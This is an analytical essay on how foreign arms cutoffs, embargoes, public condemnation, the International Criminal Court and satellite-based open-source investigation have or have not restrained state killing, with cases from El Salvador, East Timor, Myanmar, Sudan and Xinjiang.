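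Schwarz (1998), in *Dirty Hands*, attributes the decline in killings mostly to American pressure, but also to the fact that so many of the targets were already dead. Schwarz had studied the war for the Pentagon and found American officers who believed that the murders of 1980 and 1981 had saved the government by destroying the guerrillas' network in the capital. A shortage of targets would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one, and the death squads' burst of activity in late 1983 suggests that they still had targets left.

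The CIA offers other explanations for the drop in murders. The army began to do better in the war in January 1984, which may have made murder seem less necessary. The far right also thought it could win that spring's presidential election and had reason to avoid scandal. José Napoleón Duarte, who defeated its candidate, brought the police under firmer control, but he took office only in June, too late to explain the first large drop of 1984. The other two explanations are harder to dismiss because they fit the timing, but the evidence that officers themselves connected their concessions with American aid counts against them.

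Death squads were never the main killers in El Salvador. Tutela Legal recorded 1,048 killings of civilians by the armed forces and their allies in the second half of 1984. It attributed 40 to death squads and most of the rest to indiscriminate attacks in areas where the guerrillas had support. Americas Watch thought the army and air force might have stepped up these attacks. Tufts University's *El Salvador* notes that Congress approved a very large increase in military aid after the 1984 election, so Washington was rewarding the army for killing fewer people in the capital while equipping it to bomb the countryside. Civilian deaths still fell, from 5,962 in 1982 to 1,655 in 1985, according to church monitors.

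The political scientist Walter Ladwig, interviewed in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), found that the Salvadoran government complied more when Washington attached conditions to its aid than when it gave freely and hoped for goodwill. When Washington relaxed the conditions in the mid-1980s, reform stopped and political violence gradually returned. Schwarz is more sceptical about the whole effort, arguing that Salvadoran officers could not take seriously a threat to end aid while Washington kept declaring that the guerrillas must not win.

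Both can be right, since the army could meet Bush's central demand by posting a few dozen men abroad, which did not endanger it. It would not put officers on trial, and by early 1985 no member of the regular armed forces had been criminally punished for abuses against Salvadorans in more than five years. The army gave way on larger matters only when the Cold War ended and the US government no longer cared much who won. The United States cut military aid in 1990, after soldiers had murdered six Jesuit priests, and peace followed in 1992.

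### East Timor, 1999

Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 with largely American equipment. At least 100,000 people died over the next 24 years, most of them from hunger and disease. For most of that time, Indonesia's suppliers continued to arm it. In 1999 President B. J. Habibie let the territory vote on its future. The National Security Archive's *U.S. sought to preserve close ties to Indonesian military* (2019) shows that the U.S. government knew for months that the Indonesian army was arming and directing militias there. When 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, the militias killed hundreds of people, burned much of the capital and drove at least 200,000 across the border.

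Habibie refused to admit an international force to East Timor on 9 September 1999 but accepted one on 12 September. Between those dates, President Clinton suspended all American military sales to Indonesia, which amounted to about $100 million in purchases according to Holland (1999), in *Clinton suspends U.S. military sales to Indonesia*. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also suspended their programmes. According to Niksch (1999), in *East Timor Crisis*, Australian-led troops landed on 20 September, most of the militias fled, and the last Indonesian soldiers left by the end of October.

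Losing weapons was probably a smaller threat to Indonesia than losing financial support. The American military-related assistance at stake was $5.4 million for the coming year. Indonesia was still recovering from a financial collapse, and The Christian Science Monitor's *What made Indonesia accept peacekeepers* counted $5.9 billion in pledged budget support and up to $8 billion in debt rescheduling at risk. The loss of military ties may have mattered more to the generals as a sign that their oldest friends had turned against them than as a material loss.

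Habibie may also have wanted the troops. An Indonesian economist told the newspaper that most of his colleagues thought the threat of sanctions was a bluff, which Habibie used against the army in a power struggle with its commander, General Wiranto. Even on this account, foreign pressure contributed to the outcome, because Habibie needed the threat to use against the army. But if the economist was right, the same threat might have failed against a united government.

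Wiranto gave the Americans a more dignified explanation. In the U.S. Embassy Jakarta cable *SecDef Call on General Wiranto* (1999), he credits the visit of a UN Security Council team and conversations with American commanders. A general in his position was unlikely to admit that he had been coerced. But the visit did matter. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Mission to Indonesia* (1999) records the team's finding that the government's account of events did not match what UN staff told them.

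The army may have given in because it had nearly finished what it set out to do. By 12 September the militias had already destroyed much of East Timor, so the generals had less to lose by letting foreigners in than they would have had a week earlier. The timing alone is not enough to establish this. The territory was also unusually easy to give up, because it was small and poor and the UN had never recognised it as Indonesian.

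Pressure in the spring, before the vote, might have prevented most of the killing. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2000* says that countries with influence held back for fear of upsetting Indonesia's economic recovery and move to democracy. A diplomat in Jakarta told The Christian Science Monitor that September, "Indonesia matters, and East Timor doesn't."

### Myanmar and Sudan

Myanmar's army has depended heavily on air power since its 2021 coup, because rebels hold much of the countryside. On 11 April 2023 one of its jets bombed a gathering in the village of Pazigyi and killed about 170 people, 40 of them children. *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* (2023), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on Myanmar, traced the jet to Russia and concluded that the bombs probably contained raw materials from private foreign suppliers. In all, the Rapporteur found more than 12,500 purchases or shipments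 for the army since the coup. Of these, Russia supplied $406 million worth, China $267 million, Singapore $254 million, India $51 million and Thailand $28 million, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Russia and China supplied two-thirds of this and had no wish to stop it. Thai firms later took over some of Singapore's share.

China has used its influence in Myanmar mainly to help the army. In April 2025, under Chinese pressure, an ethnic rebel group handed back Lashio, the largest town the rebels had captured. That August, the strongest ethnic army told its allies it could no longer supply them with weapons, again because of Chinese pressure. China wants quiet on its border and safe routes for its pipelines, and by then it seems to have decided that the generals were more likely than the rebels to provide them.

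The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary that has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023, grew out of the militias responsible for much of the killing in Darfur twenty years ago. UN experts, journalists and American officials have reported that the United Arab Emirates arms it, which the Emirates deny. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had seen these deliveries grow that year, and that they included Chinese-made drones, artillery and ammunition.

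The RSF captured the city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, after a siege of about eighteen months. The UN human rights office has documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, and satellite images supported survivors' accounts. Some of the killers used rifles at close range, and no embargo could have prevented that in October. But without drones and artillery, the RSF might not have captured the city and got close enough to shoot its inhabitants.

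The Emirates, the RSF's reported arms supplier, buy many of their own weapons from the United States, so Washington could have put pressure on them. Instead, in May 2025 it approved sales of helicopters and fighter parts to the Emirates worth about $1.4 billion. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for an end to the RSF's arms supply in November, after El Fasher had fallen.

### What studies of arms and embargoes have found

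Countries that import more weapons tend to have worse human rights records, as Shannon Blanton found for developing countries between 1982 and 1992. This may only reflect the selection problem, because a government facing a revolt both buys arms and represses people.

Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu studied the effect of American military aid in Colombia, where paramilitaries who often worked with the army killed many civilians. They compared districts with and without army bases. For each 1 percent rise in aid, paramilitary attacks rose by about 1.5 percent more in the districts with bases, while guerrilla attacks did not fall. To rule out the possibility that aid was rising in response to violence in Colombia, they used only the part of the change in aid that followed American military spending in other regions. Their result concerns one country and one kind of ally, but it is better evidence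 than most that military aid can cause killing. By the same reasoning, withdrawing aid could save lives even if the government refused every demand.

Military aid does not seem to make governments much more obedient. In 2011 Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li found that countries receiving more American military aid generally cooperated less with American foreign policy. A likely reason is that the United States gives the most aid to governments that know it can't do without them.

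Exporters obey arms embargoes more often than the embargoes' reputation suggests. Jennifer Erickson examined legal arms exports from 1981 to 2004 and found that governments sold less, on average, to countries under embargo. Her data did not cover smuggling. But a 2007 study of 27 UN arms embargoes by researchers in Stockholm and Uppsala found that the target's behaviour improved only about a quarter of the time, or nearly half the time where UN peacekeepers were present. Peacekeepers may help by watching airfields and borders, but they also tend to arrive when the fighting is already winding down, which could explain some of the difference.

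The design of an embargo can defeat its purpose. The UN's 2004 embargo on Darfur did not cover the rest of Sudan, so weapons could enter the country legally and travel west by road to Darfur. In 1991 the UN banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia. The ban mostly hurt the Bosnian government, which had few tanks and little artillery, while Bosnian Serb forces had inherited both from the Yugoslav army.

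### Why patrons hesitate

Patrons usually arm a government because they want something from it, such as a base, a defeated insurgency or a vote at the UN. Cutting off supplies puts that at risk, and the government knows this. In El Salvador, this weakened American threats for a decade.

Patrons also fear that a rival will take their place. In October 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, President Trump refused to stop arms sales, saying the Saudis would buy from Russia or China instead. A country can turn to a new supplier over a few years. Indonesia bought its first Russian fighters in 2003, four years after losing American supplies. But an air force cannot switch in the middle of a war, because Russian parts don't fit American jets, and its pilots and mechanics would need retraining. In 2018 Saudi Arabia was bombing Yemen with American and British aircraft that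 foreign contractors helped to maintain, so its suppliers could have hampered the campaign long before any replacements arrived.

Russia has also become a less dependable alternative. Its arms exports fell by 64 percent between 2015–19 and 2020–24, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the American share of the world market rose to 43 percent. This concentration would probably make American threats to cut off arms more frightening if rulers expected Washington to carry them out in response to a massacre.

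Profit also gives suppliers a reason to keep selling arms, though the sums are often small. The sales that Clinton suspended in 1999 mattered to particular firms and the politicians who represented their workers, though they were trivial for the American economy, and nobody with comparable influence stood to gain from an embargo.

### Home production and cheap drones

An embargo gives its target a reason to make its own weapons. South Africa, under a mandatory UN embargo from 1977, built an arms industry that supplied its army and exported artillery. It had more trouble with aircraft, and by the late 1980s its ageing French fighters were at a disadvantage against newer Soviet ones over Angola. Myanmar's factories make rifles, ammunition and bombs, but they need imported metals, fuses and machine tools. Outsiders can still obstruct these imports, though steel is much harder to identify as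 military than a fighter jet.

Cheap aircraft further weaken suppliers' leverage over rulers. In October 2025 a Myanmar soldier in a paramotor, a paraglider with a small engine on the pilot's back, dropped bombs on a festival crowd and killed at least 24 people. A paramotor costs a few thousand dollars and runs on ordinary petrol. Small attack drones can cost a few hundred dollars each, and an army can assemble them from parts sold to hobbyists and farmers.

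China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras inside them. An army that replaces jets with drones therefore no longer needs Western or Russian suppliers but depends on Chinese factories, unless it can make the parts, and eventually the automated forces, itself. China tightened export controls on drone parts in 2024, citing the risk of military use, but both sides in Ukraine have continued to get them through traders.

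## Public condemnation and international courts

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 as his personal property and answered to nobody who lived there. His army and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, burned villages that refused, and shot or mutilated many people. Hunger and disease killed many more. Nobody took a census, and estimates of the total loss of life range from about one million to ten million. Leopold needed Congolese labour, but that gave the workers little protection, because a company that strips a district's vines in a few years has little reason to keep its people alive afterwards.

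Around 1900 Edmund Morel, a clerk with the Liverpool shipping line that served the Congo, noticed that its ships reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and returned with little except officers, guns and ammunition. Since almost nothing was going out to pay for the rubber, he concluded that it came from forced labour. Missionaries supplied testimony and photographs. The House of Commons condemned Leopold's rule in 1903, and a report by the British consul, Roger Casement, confirmed the atrocities the next year. Morel then helped found the Congo Reform Association, which held mass meetings across Britain and soon had an American branch. In 1908 Leopold handed the Congo to the Belgian state.

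The campaign hurt Leopold because he depended on people outside the Congo for much of what his subjects there did not provide. Belgium's parliament had allowed him to rule a second country, lent him 25 million francs in 1890 and let Belgian officers serve in his army. Britain was one of the powers that guaranteed Belgium's independence, so Belgian politicians could not ignore a quarrel with it. Britain had also signed the 1885 agreement in which the colonial powers promised free trade in the Congo and better treatment of Africans, which gave it grounds to question his right to rule there.

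Leopold needed less from the United States, mainly that it not side with Britain. It had been the first country to recognise his claim to the Congo, and in 1906 he gave American investors large concessions there to keep its goodwill. That December, a New York newspaper exposed his paid lobbyist in Washington, and a senator called for an inquiry into the Congo. The same month, Belgium's parliament agreed to consider annexing the territory.

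Other factors helped Morel's campaign. Some British merchants backed him because Leopold had shut them out of the Congo's trade. Leopold could also give up the colony easily, because Belgium took over its debts and granted him another 50 million francs. Few rulers today could find a parliament willing to buy their country. The rubber terror subsided partly because the vines were running out and Asian plantations were about to undercut wild rubber. Forced labour continued under Belgian rule.

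### How pressure returns to the ruler

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this kind of campaign a boomerang. People who cannot influence their own government pass information to allies abroad. The allies check it, publicise it and lobby their own governments or international organisations, which then press the government responsible.

Argentina is one of their main examples. After the army seized power in 1976, it kidnapped and killed thousands of people. Relatives and lawyers got lists of the missing to Amnesty International and exiles. The US Congress cut off military aid, and in 1978 Washington held up credit for a dam until the generals agreed to admit inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Disappearances fell steeply that year and the next. As in El Salvador, though, the army had by then killed most of the people it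 was targeting.

If a ruler has crushed every local group, someone else has to inform the outside world. In the Congo, missionaries, a consul and a clerk reading shipping accounts did this. Refugees, defectors and, increasingly, investigators working remotely can do it too. But local groups also know which demands would help, and they can use any concession the ruler makes. Amanda Murdie and David Davis found in 2012 that condemnation by human rights organisations was followed by improvement mainly where such organisations were also active inside the country, or where other governments and international bodies joined in.

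North Korea has no independent local groups. The UN commission that reported on its prison camps in 2014 could not enter the country and relied on interviews with escapees and other witnesses. When a draft UN resolution proposed referring the case to the International Criminal Court, North Korean diplomats offered to let in a UN investigator if the sponsors dropped that passage. The sponsors refused and the offer lapsed. Even this government cared enough about disgrace, or about the court, to bargain over the resolution's wording, but it offered nothing for the prisoners.

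A closed country may also escape attention. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) lists eleven countries with the worst score for state violence in 2000. Of these, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among the ten countries that Amnesty publicised most, a group that also included the United Kingdom and the United States. North Korea drew far less publicity over the years than Cuba or Turkey.

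### What the statistical studies found

Hafner-Burton compared public condemnation of governments in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 with their conduct a year later, allowing for each country's past record, income, population, wars, treaties and democracy. Hafner-Burton scored condemnation from 0 to 3, with a point each for criticism by Amnesty, by *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, and by the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of member states since replaced by the Human Rights Council.

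Torture and disappearances rose slightly after condemnation. On a scale from 0 to 2, governments condemned by all three sources scored about 0.14 higher for torture and 0.09 higher for disappearances than governments condemned by none. Killing also appeared to rise, but those estimates were less certain. Violations of political rights tended to fall, though not significantly in the main analysis.

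Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments can pass an election law more easily than they can control their police, while others hold the elections that foreigners want but beat up the opposition to avoid losing. Closer monitoring of condemned governments could also explain such small increases.

Studies of killing itself are more encouraging. Matthew Krain, who found that sanctions had no effect on the severity of genocides and politicides, reported in 2012 that condemnation reduced it. In episodes under way between 1976 and 2008, criticism by Amnesty International, the Western press and the UN Commission on Human Rights was each associated with fewer deaths.

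It is surprising that public condemnation succeeds where sanctions fail. One possible reason is that the disgrace falls on the ruler himself, and publicity may also make him fear something worse, such as an invasion. But journalists and campaigners pay most attention when killing is at its height, and killing usually declines after a peak, so some of the decline might have happened without condemnation. Controlling for the previous year's killing only partly removes this problem, because the usual severity scale is so coarse.

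DeMeritt (2012), in *International Organizations and Government Killing*, also studied deliberate killing by governments and found that condemnation by human rights organisations and the UN was associated with a lower chance of killing and with fewer deaths where killing occurred. Condemnation was better at preventing killing than at limiting it later, which fits the idea that a ruler has most to lose before the first massacre. DeMeritt's theory starts from the fact that governments delegate killing to individuals. If condemnation works by making those individuals hesitate, it would not have that effect where a ruler used machines to kill.

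These results need not contradict Hafner-Burton's. Murder attracts the harshest criticism, so a government under scrutiny might kill less and torture more. DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad tested this in 2019, using data on which abuses the UN's human rights bodies had condemned. Condemnation of one abuse was associated with a fall in that abuse and a rise in others. The UN had condemned a single abuse on its own in only 17 percent of the cases, which makes the effects hard to separate, and DeMeritt and Conrad were reluctant to call the link causal. If the pattern is real, condemning killings may save some people the government would otherwise have killed, but lead it to torture others.

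Condemnation may also work differently in a dictatorship. Hendrix and Wong (2012), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, found that it was followed by improvement in autocracies, but by no change or deterioration in democracies and in regimes that mix the two. They argue that people with a free press learn little from foreign criticism that they haven't already heard. This result is hopeful for countries whose rulers have silenced everyone at home. But Hafner-Burton found that condemned democracies behaved no better or worse than other condemned governments, and Murdie and Davis's finding suggests that silencing local groups makes condemnation less effective.

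There is too little research on mass killing to settle whether public condemnation restrains it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 reports, only two of them on mass atrocities, and calls the findings mixed.

### Backlash

Condemnation can also make a ruler more popular. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that people often hear criticism from abroad as contempt for their whole nation, and rally round the leader who defies it. One of Snyder's examples is Uhuru Kenyatta, whom the International Criminal Court had charged over the violence that killed more than 1,000 people after Kenya's 2007 election. Kenyatta campaigned against the court as imperialist and won the presidency in 2013.

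In Kenya, however, the charges also helped bring former opponents together. Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, had been on opposite sides in 2007, but both faced charges and wanted to defeat the court. With their communities allied, the 2013 election was far more peaceful. The charges against both men later collapsed amid accusations that witnesses had been bribed or intimidated.

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that leaders defy criticism because defiance benefits them politically at home, especially when the critic is a rival country. Terman and Erik Voeten studied the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record and found that governments criticized their friends less harshly but were more willing to accept recommendations from them. Criticism from a patron should therefore have the most influence on a ruler, but patrons are the least inclined to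 criticize.

Rivals have reasons to criticise whether or not it helps. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate 2025) reports two survey experiments in which Americans thought better of their government when it condemned abuses abroad, and also became slightly more tolerant of abuses in the United States. If a speech wins votes at home, the accused ruler learns very little from it about whether the speaker would do anything that required more sacrifice.

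Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons questioned some of the evidence for backlash in 2021. They argued that researchers have been too quick to infer that governments offset one improvement with another abuse. If one abuse falls and another rises after foreign pressure, the government has not necessarily traded one for the other. The pressure might, for instance, encourage protests that the police then break up. The three researchers re-examined two prominent findings of this kind and found weak evidence of deliberate offsetting.

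Snyder also says that shaming is least likely to backfire when it targets specific acts instead of popular beliefs or customs. A massacre by the secret police would seem to qualify, though it may not if much of the public dislikes the victims. In Myanmar, for example, crowds rallied in support of Aung San Suu Kyi in 2019 when she went to The Hague to defend the country against a charge of genocide against the Rohingya.

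Backlash of this kind helps a ruler who needs popularity. A ruler who needed nothing from his subjects would gain or lose little from their opinion of him, so foreign condemnation would matter only if foreigners acted on it.

### Whether the International Criminal Court deters killing

The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in The Hague in 2002 to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It can act on crimes committed in its roughly 125 member states or by their citizens, and on cases that the UN Security Council refers to it. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members. The court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests.

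In 2016, Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons published the first systematic study of whether the International Criminal Court deters killing. Using records from 1989 to 2011, they compared how often governments and rebel groups deliberately killed civilians before and after the court existed. They concluded that the court deters some governments, and those rebels who want foreigners to regard them as legitimate. They argued that killers fear prison, but also that they can lose aid, allies and support at home if they are investigated. A self-sufficient ruler would lack the foreign and domestic ties that this second kind of deterrence depends on.

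Many governments that joined the International Criminal Court had no plans to kill anyone, so their restraint may not be due to membership. Simmons and Allison Danner found in 2010 that governments with recent civil wars and weak courts also joined readily, perhaps to show that they would restrain themselves. But these governments may have joined because they already intended to behave better, which would have had much the same effect without the court.

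Another objection is that the threat of trial gives a guilty leader a reason to stay in power. In 1998 British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, which showed that leaders could be arrested abroad even after leaving office. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities have since become much less likely than others to flee into exile. He also found signs that leaders have become less likely to commit atrocities. The court may therefore help potential victims in countries at peace but harm people whose rulers have already begun killing.

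In Sudan, the threat of prosecution did little for people already under attack. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in March 2009 over the killing in Darfur, and his government immediately expelled 13 foreign aid organisations. Bashir travelled to several of the court's member states over the next decade without being arrested. His generals overthrew him in 2019, but Sudan has not handed him over. The court convicted a commander of the Darfur militias in October 2025, more than twenty years after the crimes.

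Former rulers are easier to arrest than sitting ones. Rodrigo Duterte, whose anti-drug campaign as president of the Philippines killed thousands of people, left office in 2022. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague, after his family fell out with his successor. A ruler who expects to hold power until he dies, and whose guards or machines will keep protecting him, has less reason to fear such an arrest.

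### Warrants for sitting leaders and American sanctions

The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit that summer in South Africa, a member of the court, but Mongolia, also a member, received him with an honour guard in 2024. In November 2024 the court issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, over the war in Gaza. Hungary, then a member, welcomed him the following April. In July 2025 the court issued a warrant for the Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, for persecuting women and girls. He seldom leaves the city of Kandahar, so being unable to travel hardly affects him.

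The warrants for Israeli leaders have harmed the International Criminal Court more than the accused. President Trump authorised sanctions on its officials in February 2025, and the United States has since imposed them on more than a dozen people, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), these sanctions freeze the court's assets under American jurisdiction and restrict its dealings with Americans, with exemptions for computer services, staff pensions and detainees.

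The United States is using its control of financial hubs against the International Criminal Court, much as it has against Myanmar's generals. A 180-day licence lets the court keep running until 7 April 2027, and the State Department says member states should use the time to address American objections. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). He also expects America's allies, many of them members of the court, to join in.

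The International Criminal Court says it will carry on, and three of its judges are suing the US government, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports. The committee that acts for the member states said it "regrets" the sanctions and called for their removal. Jimenez Martinez (2026) criticises this response as too weak in *Regret Is Not a Defence*. The members also had to move their annual meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight. Jimenez Martinez (2026) explains in *Governing Under Siege* that some court officials were under sanctions and that visa restrictions would have kept out some delegates and many campaigners.

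Sanctions on the whole court threaten all its cases, including those over Darfur and Ukraine. In 2023, President Biden ordered American agencies to give the court evidence of Russian crimes. If banks and suppliers now refuse to deal with the court, prosecutors will find it harder to pay investigators and protect witnesses.

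## Satellite images and open-source investigation of atrocities

Investigators can document many atrocities without entering the country, using satellite images, videos posted online and leaked files. Such evidence has often proved that killings happened. Campaigners also hope that it will move foreign governments to act and deter killers who know they are being watched, but there is little sign that it does either.

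### What investigators can see from orbit

The sharpness of an image depends on how much ground each pixel covers:

| Type of image | Width of one pixel | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Heat sensors | 375 m to 1 km | Large fires, several times a day |
| Landsat (free, from the US government) | 30 m | Burned villages |
| Radar | About 10 m | Razed buildings, even at night or under cloud |
| Daily commercial images | About 3 m | Demolished blocks, large trenches |
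| Sharpest commercial images | About 30 cm | Guard towers, vehicles, graves, objects the size of bodies |

Even in the sharpest images, a person lying on the ground is only about six pixels long and two wide, so analysts report objects "consistent with" bodies and look for other evidence.

Coarse images are useful because each covers a large area. Burning a village changes how the ground reflects sunlight. According to Claremont Graduate University's *Eyes in the Skies*, the researcher Andrew Marx searched about 650 Landsat images for this change and found 2,666 villages destroyed in Darfur between 2002 and 2008. He could date some of the burnings to within two weeks. Analysts can use such results to decide where to buy sharper images. Software can do some of the searching. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) describes a model that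 learned to recognise destroyed villages from images labelled by volunteers.

Satellites miss a great deal of killing. Defense One (2015) reports that small-arms fire and violence under dense cloud are essentially invisible from space, and that images of two Nigerian towns attacked by Boko Haram gave few clues about who was responsible; witnesses provided that information.

### Locating a video and checking a leak

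In July 2018 a video spread online that showed soldiers in Cameroon leading away two women, a girl and a baby, then shooting them. The government called it fake. A BBC team matched the mountain ridge in the background to one near the village of Zelevet, then used satellite images of the buildings in view to show that the killing took place between November 2014 and February 2016.

The team used shadows to narrow the date further. An object's height divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so the sun is at 45 degrees when a man's shadow is as long as he is tall. At a known location, that angle and the shadow's direction give the time of day and two possible dates a year. The team settled on a date between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The government arrested seven soldiers, and in 2020 a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison.

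Investigators test leaked files against facts that a forger would be unlikely to know. In 2022, journalists received hacked police files from Xinjiang, in north-west China. A forensic expert checked the photographs for signs of editing, and relatives abroad recognised some of the detainees. A genuine collection can still contain an altered page, so a few successful checks do not prove that everything in it is authentic.

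### Finding the Xinjiang camps

By mid-2018 there were credible estimates that China had detained a million people in Xinjiang, most of them Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. One researcher's work suggested that there were about 1,200 camps, but outsiders had located only a few dozen. In *Interrogating China’s “Google Maps” to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers*, the architect Alison Killing explains how a team working with BuzzFeed News found many more.

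Killing looked up known camps on Baidu Maps, a Chinese equivalent of Google Maps, and noticed blank grey squares over them that vanished at closer zoom. According to a methods article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the team tested six known camps and found the squares over five. A visitor had reported that the sixth was closed, but the team later learned that Baidu did not use the squares in city centres.

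About 5 million squares in Xinjiang were blank, covering power plants, solar farms and firing ranges as well as camps. The team kept only the roughly 50,000 near towns and main roads, because camps need electricity, building materials and staff. It spent a week checking the first 10,000 and learned what a typical site looked like, often an industrial estate at the edge of a town, which let it narrow the search again.

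The team then searched recent images of the remaining places, from satellite companies outside China, for high walls, guard towers and barbed-wire pens in courtyards. They checked some sites against photographs taken on the ground and interviews with former detainees. In August 2020 they published 268 compounds, many containing two or three camps or prisons, and explained how confident they were about each.

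The true number was probably higher, since the team had set aside 99 percent of the blank squares and the method missed city centres. The images could not show who was inside or how guards treated them, so the team relied on former detainees for that. China's consulate in New York said the facilities were for vocational training and called the figure of a million detainees a "groundless lie". The US Congress later banned most imports from Xinjiang, though the maps were only part of the evidence it had.

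### Did watching villages in Darfur protect them?

In June 2007 Amnesty began publishing satellite images of 12 Darfur villages that nobody had yet attacked but that it considered at high risk. It invited the public to watch the villages on a website, Eyes on Darfur, which it said would put Sudan's government on notice. Amnesty International USA's *Darfur* reports that attackers destroyed at least part of four of the villages between January 2008 and March 2009.

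That figure alone cannot show whether the monitoring helped. With only 12 villages, four attacks are consistent with an underlying risk of about 10 to 65 percent, and nobody knows what the risk would have been without the website.

In *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, the political scientist Grant Gordon assessed whether Amnesty's project in Darfur had reduced violence, as part of a wider study of monitoring. Gordon compared the areas that Amnesty watched with areas that it did not, and found that monitoring was associated with more violence, both during the project and in later years.

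One possible explanation is that Sudan's government wanted to show that it would not be intimidated. Another is that commanders took Amnesty's interest in a village as a sign that its people were helping the rebels. But the selection problem arises here too, because Amnesty chose these villages for the danger they were in. The study also covered few villages, and there seems to be no published replication. It gives reason to doubt that watching villages protects the people in them, but it is only weak evidence that watching harms them.

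The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney helped found in December 2010, tried something similar on a larger scale along the border between Sudan and what became South Sudan. It published evidence of mass graves in the town of Kadugli while killings there were still being reported. Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013), who were the project's analysts for its first eighteen months, assessed that period in *While We Watched*. They found no evidence that the project had changed the behaviour of armed groups or foreign governments. They had no comparison group, but any bias from their work on the project would probably have favoured a better result.

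They thought part of the problem was that governments had better satellites and their own secret intelligence. Officials may therefore learn little from public images, though the images do make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

Publishing images quickly can also help attackers find targets. In January 2012 the project reported on a road under construction in South Kordofan, and soon afterwards rebels captured 29 Chinese road workers in the area. Nobody has shown that the rebels used the report. In November 2026, after Sudan's army had bombarded the town of En Nahud, Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, by contrast, withheld images and exact locations to protect civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

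### The warnings about El Fasher

Nathaniel Raymond, who had worked on the Satellite Sentinel Project, now directs the Yale lab. In July 2023, after the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) massacred Masalit civilians in West Darfur, the lab concluded that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher next. In *Written Testimony*, Raymond (2026) says he told members of the UN Security Council that they had about four months before the roads dried out. He says he asked them to send a brigade of peacekeepers from South Sudan, but no brigade came.

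The lab gave up its funding from the US State Department in January 2024 so that it could warn the public independently. That April it reported that arsonists had attacked nine villages west of the city and that the siege had begun. It had published nearly 70 reports by the time the RSF had walled the city in, and it briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times.

Governments mostly responded with statements. In June 2024 the Security Council called for an end to the siege, but the RSF continued it. British officials drew up four plans for protecting civilians in Sudan, and the government chose the "least ambitious" because of its budget, according to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025). In April 2025 the lab warned the staff of David Lammy, then foreign secretary, that an attack on Zamzam, a huge camp near the city, was imminent.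 Raymond says Lammy, who was hosting a conference on Sudan that month, made no public statement about the danger before the camp fell. Lammy did condemn RSF atrocities in August.

When a parliamentary committee asked whether Britain had put its relationship with the United Arab Emirates first, Raymond answered, "100%" (International Development Committee, *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026). This is one side's account of British motives, but it is harder to dispute that Britain had the warnings.

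Satellite images from 27 October 2025, the day after El-Fasher fell, showed body-sized objects and reddish patches of ground that were not in earlier images, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports that by 28 November the Yale lab had found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains.

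About 90 burial mounds appeared in a cemetery in the weeks before the takeover, but none appeared in the month after it (Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’*). People had surely not stopped dying, so residents probably could no longer bury their dead.

The images cannot show how many people died. The Yale lab combined them with reports from people on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalism, and estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered by the end of November. The UN counted just over 6,000 for the first days. If all the victims had lain in the 150 clusters, each cluster would have held an average of 40 bodies by the UN's count, or 400 by the lab's estimate.

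News that blood was visible from space brought the war more attention than it had ever had. A specialist quoted in CJR's *How Bloodstains Photographed from Space Brought Attention to a Forgotten War* (2026) still called the coverage "too little, too late". Britain imposed sanctions on four people that December and helped found a coalition to prevent atrocities in Sudan in February 2026. When the RSF threatened another city, El Obeid, Britain called in July for an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council, which led to an inquiry (UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026)). According to Diarra's *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026), El Fasher once had more than a million people and now has fewer than 70,000.

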